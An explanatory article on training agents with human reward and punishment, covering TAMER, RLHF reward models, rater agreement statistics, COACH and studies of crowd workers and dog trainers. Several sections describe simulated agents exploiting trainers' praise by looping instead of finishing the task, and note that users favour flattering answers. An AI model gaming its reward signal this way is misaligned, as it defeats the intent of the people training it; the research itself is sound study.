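# How reliable is human reward and punishment as training feedback, and who should give it?

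## What does it mean to train a machine with human reward and punishment?

Training from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which people judge what a program does and the program changes its behaviour to earn better judgments. A person might press a "good" or "bad" button while a robot moves, or choose between two answers from a language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot. Developers use these methods when they cannot write what they want in code but expect people to recognise it when they see it. Any mistakes or biases in the judgments also affect the training, so it matters how reliable the judges are and whether some groups of people judge better than others.

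### Learning from reward

These methods grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. For example, a small robot might be in an office corridor with a charging dock at the right-hand end. The robot is the agent. Its situation (called the "state" in textbooks) is the square of floor it stands on, its actions are rolling left and rolling right, and its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "roll right everywhere". A programmer has set a reward of 10 for reaching the dock and 0 for every other move. The robot isn't programmed with the dock's location, so it has to find the dock by moving.

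The agent's goal is a large total over the whole trip, with later rewards counting for less. If r₁ is the reward after the next move, r₂ the reward after the move that follows, and so on, the total is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, reaching the dock on the third move is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. Reaching it on the fifth move, after a detour, is worth about 6.6, so the direct route wins. With γ at 0 only the next reward counts, and the robot has no reason to prefer right to left until it stands beside the dock.

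The robot gets a reward only when it reaches the dock. After a trip with a wrong turn in it, the learning program has to work out which moves led to the reward, and it usually needs many trips to do so. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A person watching the robot could help by rewarding or punishing the first move as soon as the robot makes it.

### Live training

In live training, a person called the trainer rewards and punishes the agent while it acts. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates methods that add a signal to the task's own reward from methods that replace that reward. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) replaces it. Knox and Stone (2008) define the problem in *TAMER* so that behaviour is correct if and only if the trainer deems it correct.

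The program keeps a prediction, written Ĥ(s, a), of the reward that the trainer would give for action a in situation s. In each situation, it takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The trainer watches and presses "good" (+1), "bad" (−1) or nothing. After a press, the program moves its prediction for that action part of the way towards the reward the trainer gave.

The robot in the corridor starts with both predictions at 0, and its program closes half the gap between prediction and feedback each time. The robot rolls left, the trainer presses "bad", and the prediction for left falls to −0.5. The prediction for right is still 0, which is now higher, so the next time the robot is on that square it rolls right, and a "good" raises that prediction to +0.5. If the trainer then punishes the correct move by mistake, the prediction for right drops to −0.25. That is still above −0.5,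 so the robot keeps rolling right. A second mistake in a row lowers it to −0.625, and the robot rolls left. Practical versions predict from features of the situation instead of storing one number per square, so feedback in one place carries over to similar places, and so do the trainer's mistakes.

The original TAMER takes only the next human reward into account. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes this as setting γ to 0, the same setting that left the robot helpless with a programmed reward. It can work with human reward because, as Knox and Stone assume, the trainer has already thought about consequences, so a "good" for rolling right means that right leads to the dock.

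Delayed reactions and changing standards complicate training with human feedback. People need a moment to react, so when an agent acts several times a second, nobody can tell which action a reward or punishment was for. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, therefore draw on studies of human response times and spread the credit for each reward or punishment over the recent actions it might refer to. They also expect trainers to raise their standards as the agent improves, so a move that earned praise early on may earn none later, and the program has to adapt.

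Silence is harder to interpret. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey, describes the trainer's judgment as a function with three values, −1, 0 and +1, which suggests that 0 is a neutral judgment. Knox and Stone's algorithm skips the update when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may be inattentive or may have left, satisfied with the result. Skipping the update matters more for some trainers than for others, because they have different strategies for when to respond and when to stay silent after correct and incorrect actions.

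The method is attractive because it requires little skill from the trainer. Someone who could never fly a helicopter, even in simulation, may still see whether it is flying well and press a button to reward or punish it. Knox and Stone contrast this with demonstrating a task, which requires being able to do it, and with giving advice, which requires knowing why something went wrong.

### Comparing finished outputs

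In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a language model's finished answers, which may run to several paragraphs, because developers want a verdict on the whole answer. A rater reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers prefer comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Many rating forms offer grades such as "much better" and "slightly better", but developers commonly reduce these to a simple choice between the two answers before training. The preferred answer may still be wrong, since the rater has only judged it better than the other.

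The developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same human comparisons.

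The formula gives each answer a single score, even though many people did the judging. If 60 of 100 raters prefer a brief answer and 40 prefer a detailed one, the brief answer's fitted score is about 0.4 points higher. The gap could be the same if all 100 preferred the brief answer but many of them clicked carelessly. In either case, training on the scores pushes the model towards the brief answer, and if the push is strong enough, the model almost never gives the detailed one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the related worry that a system can collapse several acceptable answers into one target.

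TAMER and RLHF both build a predictor of human approval and use it to steer behaviour, but they differ in how quickly a person's mistakes can be corrected. A live trainer who rewards the wrong move sees the robot repeat it and can punish it immediately. An RLHF rater has usually finished before the model trains on her choices, so her mistakes go uncorrected until the developers notice them or collect another batch of comparisons.

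### Five things that "reliable" can mean

People who call feedback reliable may mean that it has any of five properties: accuracy, self-consistency, agreement, absence of bias, and validity. A person's feedback can have one of these and lack another.

Accuracy is how often a judgment matches the right answer. In live-training experiments, the researcher usually sets the task and knows which actions are correct, so they can estimate a trainer's error rate ε, the probability of mistaking a correct action for an incorrect one or the reverse. For language models, accuracy is often poorly defined because, as *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) points out, most RLHF tasks are open-ended and lack the objective answers of mathematics or programming.

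Self-consistency is how often a person gives the same judgment when shown the same case again. A rater who always prefers the longer answer is perfectly self-consistent, but she is wrong whenever the shorter answer is better, and repeating the question will not reveal these errors.

A rater who always chooses the longer answer has a bias, an error that goes in one direction. A tired colleague who knows the right answer but flips a coin on one comparison in three makes random errors instead. He is right 83% of the time and, if his slips are independent, repeats his own judgment only 72% of the time, so he looks much worse than she does on a test of self-consistency. But a majority vote of three raters like him is right 93% of the time, and more raters would do better still. Adding raters who share her bias doesn't improve the result, because they all make the same errors.

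Feedback can also be biased even when it is highly accurate overall. For example, a trainer might judge nine moves in ten correctly, but make every mistake by punishing the robot for backing away from an obstacle. Her average accuracy over all moves would look excellent, but the robot would never learn to back away.

Agreement is how often two people give the same judgment on the same case. It can be high even when everyone is mistaken. For example, two raters without medical training may both pick the fluent answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, make the general point using witnesses, who may share a prejudice and still be objectively wrong. Low agreement doesn't prove that somebody made a mistake, either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a detailed answer that one user prefers and another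 finds too wordy. Each user could be entirely self-consistent.

A rating is valid if it measures what the rater was asked to judge. Suppose a rater is asked which of two summaries is more faithful to an article, but she picks the one that reads better without reading the article. She is usually right, because careful writers tend to be accurate, so her ratings would score well if checked against the article, even though they measure style. Once training has produced a model that writes polished but unfaithful summaries, her ratings will be wrong on the very outputs that the training encouraged.

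*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a sharper doubt about validity. It argues that many responses in RLHF express no genuine preference, and that raters made a choice only because the form required one. On this view, a developer should establish that a person has a preference before deciding how to combine it with other people's, and one sign of a preference is that the person's attitude is consistent. Checking for consistency helps detect random clicking, but it would not catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, because that habit would look like a firm opinion.

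### Correcting agreement for chance

Agreement is the easiest of these properties to measure when no right answers are available, because it only requires two people to judge the same cases. Even so, developers have often just assumed it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in most methodology sections of major RLHF papers.

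A raw percentage of agreement flatters the raters, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers and make the same choice in 73. If each picks the left-hand answer half of the time, they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, or a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less.

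The correction for chance agreement lowers the score most when one label is much more common than the other. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, 95% of cases belong to one category. Two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5% of cases, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa slightly below zero. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. If one rater uses a label for 40 cases in 100 and the other for 30, chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54, and an observed agreement of 70% gives a kappa of 0.35. Fleiss's kappa applies the same kind of correction to three or more raters.

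There is no settled standard for how much agreement is enough. One widely quoted scale calls values between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", but its inventors based the boundaries on opinion. Statisticians also dispute how to estimate chance agreement, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes an increasingly popular alternative to Cohen's method.

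You can't tell from any version of kappa why raters agree. Two raters who are each right 84% of the time and make errors independently will agree on about 73% of balanced choices. Two raters who both tend to prefer long answers could agree just as often while being right no more often than chance, and if they always picked the longer answer, their kappa would be 1.

### Who gives the feedback

Projects have recruited different kinds of trainers, often for convenience. University researchers recruit students for live training because students are nearby and can sit through a session. Trainers usually get little preparation. For their Tetris experiments, Knox and Stone wrote instructions to read aloud to trainers without a computer science background, who practiced for about 10 minutes before training for about 15. Li and colleagues set up TAMER in an Amsterdam science museum, where visitors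 aged 6 to 72 trained a video-game character.

Training a machine with reward and punishment borrows from animal training, so researchers recruit dog trainers to find out whether their skill carries over to machines. Dog trainers are used to rewarding a learner that cannot follow an explanation. They often use clicker training, in which the animal first learns to associate a click with a reward, and the click then serves as the reward.

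Researchers can quickly hire hundreds of crowd workers for small tasks through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Professional raters do longer and more closely managed work. According to Lambert, they now produce the data for the most popular language models, typically through specialised vendors, under detailed written instructions and in weekly batches, the earliest of which serve largely for calibration. Developers bring in domain experts, such as physicians and programmers, for questions on which a lay rater could not tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one.

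Everyday users give feedback in passing, with a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. Some developers use this feedback for training, while others use it only to compare models. Users have one advantage over everybody else because they asked the question and know what they wanted. But this closeness may also bias their feedback, since people like answers that flatter them or echo their views. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the reply.

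## What habits do people share when they reward and punish?

Unlike a program that gives rewards, people who train an agent live praise steps along the way as well as the finish, give feedback late, give less of it as the agent improves, and judge a step partly by what they have seen the agent do before. Most of the evidence comes from crowd workers who trained virtual dogs on small grids, so it is stronger for untrained people than for those with a background in training. A learning program that misinterprets these habits can fail even when the trainer makes no mistakes.

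### Encouragement, slow reactions and fading praise

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether the reward people give fits the reward signal that reinforcement learning was designed for. When people taught a simulated robot, their feedback differed from that signal in two ways. They gave more reward than punishment, and they used reward to steer the robot towards what it should do next as well as to judge what it had just done.

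Reward given in anticipation can teach the wrong thing. Suppose the corridor robot has just rolled left, away from the dock, and the trainer presses "good" to encourage it to turn around. The program credits the press to the last move, so its prediction for rolling left goes up.

How much more people reward than punish may depend on which actions they judge. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, found no surplus of reward when 39 crowd workers had to respond to every possible step on a small grid, right or wrong. Their average response was −0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1. In an ordinary training session, the agent improves and the trainer sees more and more correct steps, which could explain some of the extra reward.

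People usually take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, according to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), which takes the figure from Knox's doctoral thesis. The delay is harmless if the agent waits for feedback after each step. But the robot in the 2017 study chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it took between 6 and 24 further actions before the trainer's response arrived.

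Trainers also give less feedback as a session goes on. Knox and colleagues saw this in 2012, and so did researchers who let users of an online chat room train a program. Trainers may respond less because the agent no longer needs correcting, or they may just be tired. Ho and colleagues measured the decline with 41 crowd workers, each of whom trained one dog over 13 "game days". The dog was scripted to improve for four days and then perform perfectly for seven. Praise for correct steps on the way to the goal fell by about 0.05 a day, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and still averaged about 0.43 on day 12. The workers had to respond to every step, but the slider started at "doing nothing", so boredom would also have pulled their responses towards zero. But they were paying attention to the dog's progress, because their daily ratings of its ability closely followed its true ability while it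 was improving (a correlation of 0.93).

### The same step, praised or punished

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment whose results fatigue could not explain. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing the green ones. The workers learned beforehand that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task from earlier training, and they saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

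After each step, the worker moved a slider whose labelled points ran from treats and praise, through "do nothing", to scolding and a mild electric shock. The researchers coded the responses from +50 to −50. Each worker watched three walks, and the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two walks, some workers saw a bad dog, some an alright dog and some a good one. In the third walk, every dog took the detour. The key measurement was the response to the first step of the third walk, which was the same for everybody.

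| Dog's behaviour in the first two walks | Mean response to the same step | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (so the dog is improving) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright (no change) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (so the dog is getting worse) | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to reward the detour when it was an improvement and to punish it otherwise. Responses in the improving group differed reliably from those in each of the other groups, while the steady and worsening groups did not differ reliably from each other. Individual responses varied widely, with standard deviations between 20 and 25 points, and MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the workers had watched only two short walks before the crucial step and tiredness would not turn a reward into a punishment.

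MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent, because it depends on the agent's current policy as well as on the action. This complicates self-consistency. A trainer who rewards a detour on Monday and punishes it on Friday would fail a test that showed her the same step twice, but she may have applied the same standard both days by judging whether the dog was doing better than usual.

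### Why this resembles an advantage

Reinforcement learning already has a quantity that behaves in this way. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows its current policy from the start. The difference is the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action has a positive advantage if it is better than what the agent would usually do in that situation, and a negative one if it is worse.

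In an earlier version of their paper, MacGlashan and colleagues use three actions, one bad, one middling and one best, to explain why an action's advantage can change sign. Suppose the dog's route through the green squares is worth 2, the detour 5 and the best route 8. If the dog almost always crosses the green, V is about 2, so the detour has an advantage of +3. Once the dog almost always takes the best route, V is about 8 and the same detour has an advantage of −3.

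The advantage also shrinks as the agent learns. If the dog takes the best route half of the time and crosses the green the other half, V is 5 and the best route earns +3. If it takes the best route 90% of the time, V is 7.4 and the same choice earns only +0.6. If it always takes that route, the advantage is 0. This feedback fades because the trainer has nothing left to improve, and it should return if the agent relapses. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that textbooks on changing behaviour recommend much the same schedule for training animals. The textbooks advise trainers to reward large improvements more than small ones, to reward a good action less as it becomes habitual, and to praise a half-right action only until the learner can do better.

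The formula fits their own data only roughly. A dog that always takes the detour has a V of 5, so the detour's advantage is 0 and a trainer who followed the formula would have stayed neutral, but the workers in the steady group gave −18.3. The formula also predicts the harshest response to the dog that was getting worse, but the workers were, if anything, harsher on the one that had not changed. They seem to have punished the dog for falling short of the target as well as for failing to improve. Praise also fades less than the formula predicts. Workers in the 13-day study by Ho and colleagues still gave praise of about 0.43 after a week of perfect performance, when the advantage of a correct step is 0.

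### COACH: a program that expects such feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning program called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. In an actor-critic program, the actor holds the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. In COACH, the trainer's feedback replaces the critic.

The policy is a set of probabilities, π(s, a), that depend on adjustable numbers, θ. After the agent takes action a and the trainer gives feedback f, the program changes θ by

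Δθ = α × ∇π(s, a) × f / π(s, a)

Here α is a learning rate that sets the size of the change, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which θ must move to make action a more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for how often the agent takes each action. Without the division, an action taken 90% of the time would gain an advantage over one taken 10% of the time just because it receives nine times as much feedback.

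The corridor robot illustrates the update. It has one preference number for left and one for right, both starting at 0. A standard formula turns these preferences into probabilities, so the robot is at first equally likely to roll left or right. The learning rate is 0.5. When the robot rolls right and the trainer gives +1, the preference for right rises to 0.25, the preference for left falls to −0.25, and the probability of rolling right becomes 62%. A second +1 for rolling right raises it to 71%. If the trainer gives no feedback, f is 0 and nothing changes, which is useful when trainers give less feedback over time.

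COACH is also guaranteed to climb to a local optimum, a policy that no small adjustment would improve, if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average. The same holds for feedback equal to Q alone, because subtracting V(s) lowers the score of every action in a situation by the same amount and leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. A real trainer cannot see the robot's policy, so she has to estimate it from what the robot does. The guarantee therefore requires more exact feedback than the workers gave the dogs.

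### Three programs, three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated Q. The agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid to a goal worth +5 while avoiding a row of squares worth -1 each. Simulated trainers gave one of three kinds of feedback, and the researchers ran each combination 99 times.

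When the only feedback was the task's own points, Q-learning did well and TAMER could fail altogether. COACH also did poorly at first because its simplest form credits only the last action. Once the researchers applied feedback to earlier actions as well, COACH reached reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning.

When the simulated trainer added a point for each correct step, TAMER did slightly better than COACH, and Q-learning performed badly because it kept collecting points instead of finishing the task. When the trainer gave the exact advantage, COACH did best. After 100 attempts with this feedback, TAMER had made no progress in 29% of runs and Q-learning was still failing in 14%. Each program was best with the feedback it was designed for, so the ranking depends on which kind real people give. People's feedback changes with the agent's performance, as the advantage does,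 but no person could compute the exact advantage the simulated trainer supplied.

The researchers also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to do five things with a ball and a cylinder, such as following the ball or going back and forth between the two objects. One of the co-authors was the trainer, using a games controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. To allow for reaction time, the program assigned each response to the action about 0.2 seconds earlier and gave some credit to the actions before that. This credit halved in less than half a second for +1 and −1 but took almost four minutes to halve for +4, so one press of +4 could reward everything the robot had done in the session.

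COACH learned all five behaviours in less than two minutes each, while TAMER learned only three. TAMER failed on the two that the trainer built from earlier behaviours. For one of these, he taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave it a +4 reward. TAMER also tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and also taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward.

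The odd result follows from how TAMER predicts reward. Suppose that after the burst of rewards, the predictions were 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward. If the program then receives a reward of 1 for staying and moves its prediction halfway toward that number, the prediction drops to 2.5, which is now lower than the one for moving forward. Any trainer whose praise fades would cause the same problem, since each reward smaller than the prediction lowers it. In COACH, a positive response always makes the action more likely. However, the TurtleBot results are a demonstration by one expert who knew both programs and deliberately used the strategies that COACH was meant to exploit.

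### The looping problem

A trainer's praise can also mislead a program even when it doesn't fade. For example, the corridor robot might start two steps from its dock, where the trip ends. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the dock and −0.5 for each step back. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the robot goes straight to the dock, it collects

1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

If it steps forward and then back, it collects 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 and is standing where it began, ready to do the same again. Each round trip starts two moves after the previous one, so it counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times as much. If the robot does this for ever, the total is

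0.55 + 0.81 × 0.55 + 0.81² × 0.55 + … = 0.55 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.9

A program that maximises total reward will therefore shuttle back and forth and never dock. This happens even though the trainer rewarded every correct step and punished every incorrect one, and anyone watching could tell from her responses what she wanted. The training fails because the program treats her feedback as a total to maximise, when she meant it as information about which steps were right.

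Researchers call this pattern a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain in reward. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create these cycles by accident.

### Signals or incentives?

Ho and colleagues used these loops to find out what people intend when they reward and punish. A child who gets candy for using the toilet might conclude that using it is a good way to get candy, or that it is what her parents want. If teachers intend the first conclusion, they are offering incentives, so they should avoid giving reward for loops. If they intend the second, they are communicating a target behaviour, and a loop in their feedback does no harm as long as the learner understands what they mean.

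The task was again to train virtual dogs, this time on a grid of nine squares. The dog started at the bottom left, and the correct route ran up the side and along the top to a house at the top right. The other four squares were a garden that the dog had to stay out of. Each of the 39 crowd workers whose average response was mentioned earlier judged 24 single steps, all by different dogs, on a slider from a shock to treats.

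The researchers then checked whether a dog could have gained reward by going in circles. They also asked the workers what a dog would accept, for example whether it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, and 35 of the 39 said it would. The researchers counted a loop through the garden only if the worker's own answers implied that a dog would welcome its mix of scolding and praise. By this standard, 36 of the 39 workers rewarded the dog overall for at least one loop. A dog that walked along the path, down through the garden and back to the start would have earned an average of 1.20 points per lap. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), a first report of the data, had found only one worker whose feedback looked designed for a learner that maximises reward.

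The results might have depended on the type of feedback, since a scolding is already a form of communication and a shock is not. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 80 new workers. Half used a scale with only physical treatment (a shock, a tap, a rub and a biscuit), and half used one with only spoken praise and scolding. The results were almost the same, with 36 of 40 workers rewarding loops on the physical scale and 35 of 40 on the spoken one.

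People might still remove the loops as training goes on, partly because they praise less over time. In a study of 37 workers whose scripted dog performed perfectly for just two days, the lap through the garden still yielded 0.67 points on the final day. In the 13-day study, after seven perfect days, the lap yielded 0.19 points, which was not reliably different from zero. But by then a real learner would have had more than a week to discover the loop.

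The hardest test for the incentive account used dogs that did learn. Ho and colleagues ran it three times, with 180 workers each time. Some dogs maximised total reward. The others ran a program the researchers call action-signalling, which treats each response as evidence about the behaviour the teacher wants. For the corridor robot, such a program might start with two equally likely targets, "always right" and "always left", and assume that trainers respond correctly 90% of the time. After one reward for rolling right, "always right" has a probability of 90%. After a punishment for rolling left, its probability rises to almost 99%. Shuttling back and forth would only add evidence for the same conclusion, so looping has no benefit.

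Workers taught every kind of dog to stay on the path, but they reliably taught only the action-signalling dogs to go into the house. The others walked back and forth collecting praise. Of these, the dogs that were better at maximising reward were mostly harder to train, and those that reached the house often did so because they had failed to find the loop that brought the most reward. Workers did not praise a dog less when it exploited their praise. In one version of the experiment, they gave slightly more praise to the dogs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

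When the researchers simulated a teacher who punished wrong turns and saved a large reward for the house, every kind of dog learned the task. Removing the dogs' random exploratory moves did not solve the human teachers' problem. Neither did replacing the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet, which shows that people's habit is not limited to training dogs. Each worker had only ten short game days, and nobody told them how the learner worked, so they might have adapted with more time or a better explanation.

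These results are strong evidence against the idea that people design their feedback for a learner that looks far ahead and maximises reward, but weaker evidence for the exact alternative that Ho and colleagues describe. When the researchers sorted the first 39 workers by feedback pattern, 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the communication account predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. This second pattern creates worse loops than the first and also misleads an action-signalling learner about which way to go. Ho and colleagues suggest that these workers were teaching "stay on the path" first and the rest later, or that they expected the dog to see the difference between path and garden for itself.

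### What people assume about the learner

If people have a learner in mind when they teach, researchers should be able to infer its properties from the learners they teach best. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, with Q-learning programs that differed in discount factor and learning rate.

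In the task, a virtual dog stood in a row of four squares, with its home just beyond the right-hand end. It started in the square next to home and returned to that square each time it went home. The teacher had to train it to go right from every square, including those it had never visited. A good teacher therefore first drives the dog away from home, using as little reward and punishment as needed, and then reverses that training once the dog reaches the far end.

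Chuang and colleagues calculated that a perfect teacher who could see the dog's internal numbers would need 11 steps on average, whatever the learning rate and discount factor. So if people taught some dogs faster than others, the difference would come from the people's expectations. The researchers recruited 791 crowd workers, excluded 42, and allowed up to 40 training steps per dog.

People taught the task fairly efficiently when the dog had a low discount factor, so that it gave most weight to the next reward, and a high learning rate, so that a single response changed its behaviour a lot. They still did worse than the perfect teacher. Showing them how each possible response would change the dog's internal numbers helped only a little, which suggests that not knowing how the dog learned wasn't their main difficulty.

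The study also leaves a gap in the case that people use reward and punishment to communicate. Chuang and colleagues show that a simple version of the action-signalling learner is mathematically equivalent to a Q-learning program with a discount factor of 0. A teacher who means "that was correct" would therefore give the same feedback, and get the same results, as one who is rewarding a learner that ignores future rewards. The main evidence for distinguishing these two teachers is the workers' opinions about dogs. Most said that a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises later, so they credited it with some foresight, yet they still rewarded loops. But that question covered only six responses in a row, and people may not apply their stated views about a dog's preferences while training one.

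### How learners avoid the loop

The trainer in the corridor could break the loop by changing any one of three numbers. Docking becomes the better choice if she raises the punishment for a step back from 0.5 to more than 0.71, raises the reward for the final step from 1 to more than about 2.1, or lowers her praise for the step before it to 0.75. To make any of these changes, she would have to consider how her rewards and punishments add up. The workers in the dog experiments did not do this, even while they watched their dogs go round in circles.

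Designers can instead change the program. With a discount factor below about 0.82, the robot in the example gains more by docking than by shuttling. TAMER uses a discount factor of 0, so under it the robot heads for the dock. Loops were not a problem for COACH either when MacGlashan and colleagues tested it in the grid, because each response raised or lowered the probability of the step just taken, and the program never added up the reward a sequence of steps would bring.

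These solutions make the agent depend more on the trainer's foresight. An agent that weighs later rewards can learn that a step she praised leads to a dead end, if something bad happens there. If it considers only her feedback on each step, it will keep taking that step until she notices the problem and changes her feedback.

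## Do students, dog trainers and crowd workers give different feedback?

People who have trained dogs often reward correct actions and ignore incorrect ones, while crowd workers usually respond to both. It is much less clear whether either group is more accurate. The direct evidence comes from one set of online studies, which a single team described in several papers. The fullest account, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), covers volunteers, many of whom had trained dogs, and crowd workers who did the same task for pay.

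### The task and the trainers

Each participant trained a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a corn field. The dog stood in the middle of the screen, and every two seconds a rat came in from one of 12 points, three on each edge. The dog could run up, down, left or right, and the correct action was to run towards the edge the rat was coming from. The learning program had no information about which points were next to each other, so it had to learn the right direction for each one separately. A dog that ran at random would be right a quarter of the time.

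The trainer could press one key to reward the dog, press another to punish it, or do nothing. The dog's actions did not affect where the next rat appeared, so it could not collect praise by going in circles, as the dogs in the garden experiments did. Every action was clearly right or wrong, so the researchers could count the trainers' mistakes. After a tutorial, each person trained a series of dogs, each starting from scratch. Trainers were to press a button to end a session when they thought the dog had learned the task or never would, and the researchers kept only the sessions that ended this way.

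The volunteers came from a game design class at North Carolina State University, which offered course credit, and from the university's computer science department mailing list, a Facebook group about positive-reinforcement training, and a Japanese dog forum. In the first volunteer study, 71 of 126 participants trained at least one dog to the end of a session. In the second, 26 of 43 did. The researchers then ran eight tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers received $0.25, plus a bonus if the dog learned the correct action for at least 90% of situations. The bonus was $0.25 or $0.75, depending on the task.

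Loftin and colleagues grouped the volunteers by how much dog-training experience they reported, and did not publish separate results for the students. The students also came from computing courses, so they may have understood better than most students what a learning program needs.

### Four training strategies

Two trainers can agree on which actions are correct and still give different feedback, because one may not respond to mistakes. Loftin and colleagues distinguish four strategies by when a trainer usually responds.

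| Strategy | After a correct action | After an incorrect action |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence |

The reward-focused strategy is common in dog training. The trainer gives a treat for the right behaviour and withholds it for the wrong one, and the dog can learn from the missing treat. A learning program could also learn from missing feedback if it knew the trainer's strategy. Silence suggests that the action was wrong if the trainer is reward-focused, and right if the trainer is punishment-focused.

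The researchers classified sessions using μ₊, the share of correct actions that received no response, and μ₋, the share of incorrect actions that received no response. A session is balanced if both are below one half, reward-focused if only μ₊ is, and punishment-focused if only μ₋ is.

Suppose a dog makes 40 correct moves and 20 incorrect ones, and its trainer responds to 36 of the correct moves and 5 of the incorrect ones. Then μ₊ is 0.10 and μ₋ is 0.75, so she is reward-focused. If she had responded to 11 of the incorrect moves, she would have been labeled balanced, even though she didn't respond to almost half of the mistakes. The labels describe a trainer's main tendency, so two people with the same label can behave quite differently.

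### How often each group used them

The table compares the volunteers with the crowd workers who trained the same cartoon dog in the first Mechanical Turk task.

| Strategy | Volunteer sessions | Crowd-worker sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 151 (85%) |
| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 25 (14%) |
| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Inactive | 3 (1%) | 1 (under 1%) |

Nearly everybody rewarded correct actions, but the groups differed in how often they responded to mistakes. In 85% of sessions with crowd workers, the trainer usually responded to mistakes, compared with 44% of sessions with volunteers.

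Experience with dogs explains some of this difference. Before training, the volunteers rated their experience on a four-point scale from "None" to "I am an Expert". In the first volunteer study, people with more experience were more likely to use a reward-focused strategy, and people with none tended to be balanced. This relationship was statistically significant at the 5% level. It looked weaker in the second volunteer study, but only four participants there had no experience, which left few people to compare the dog trainers with.

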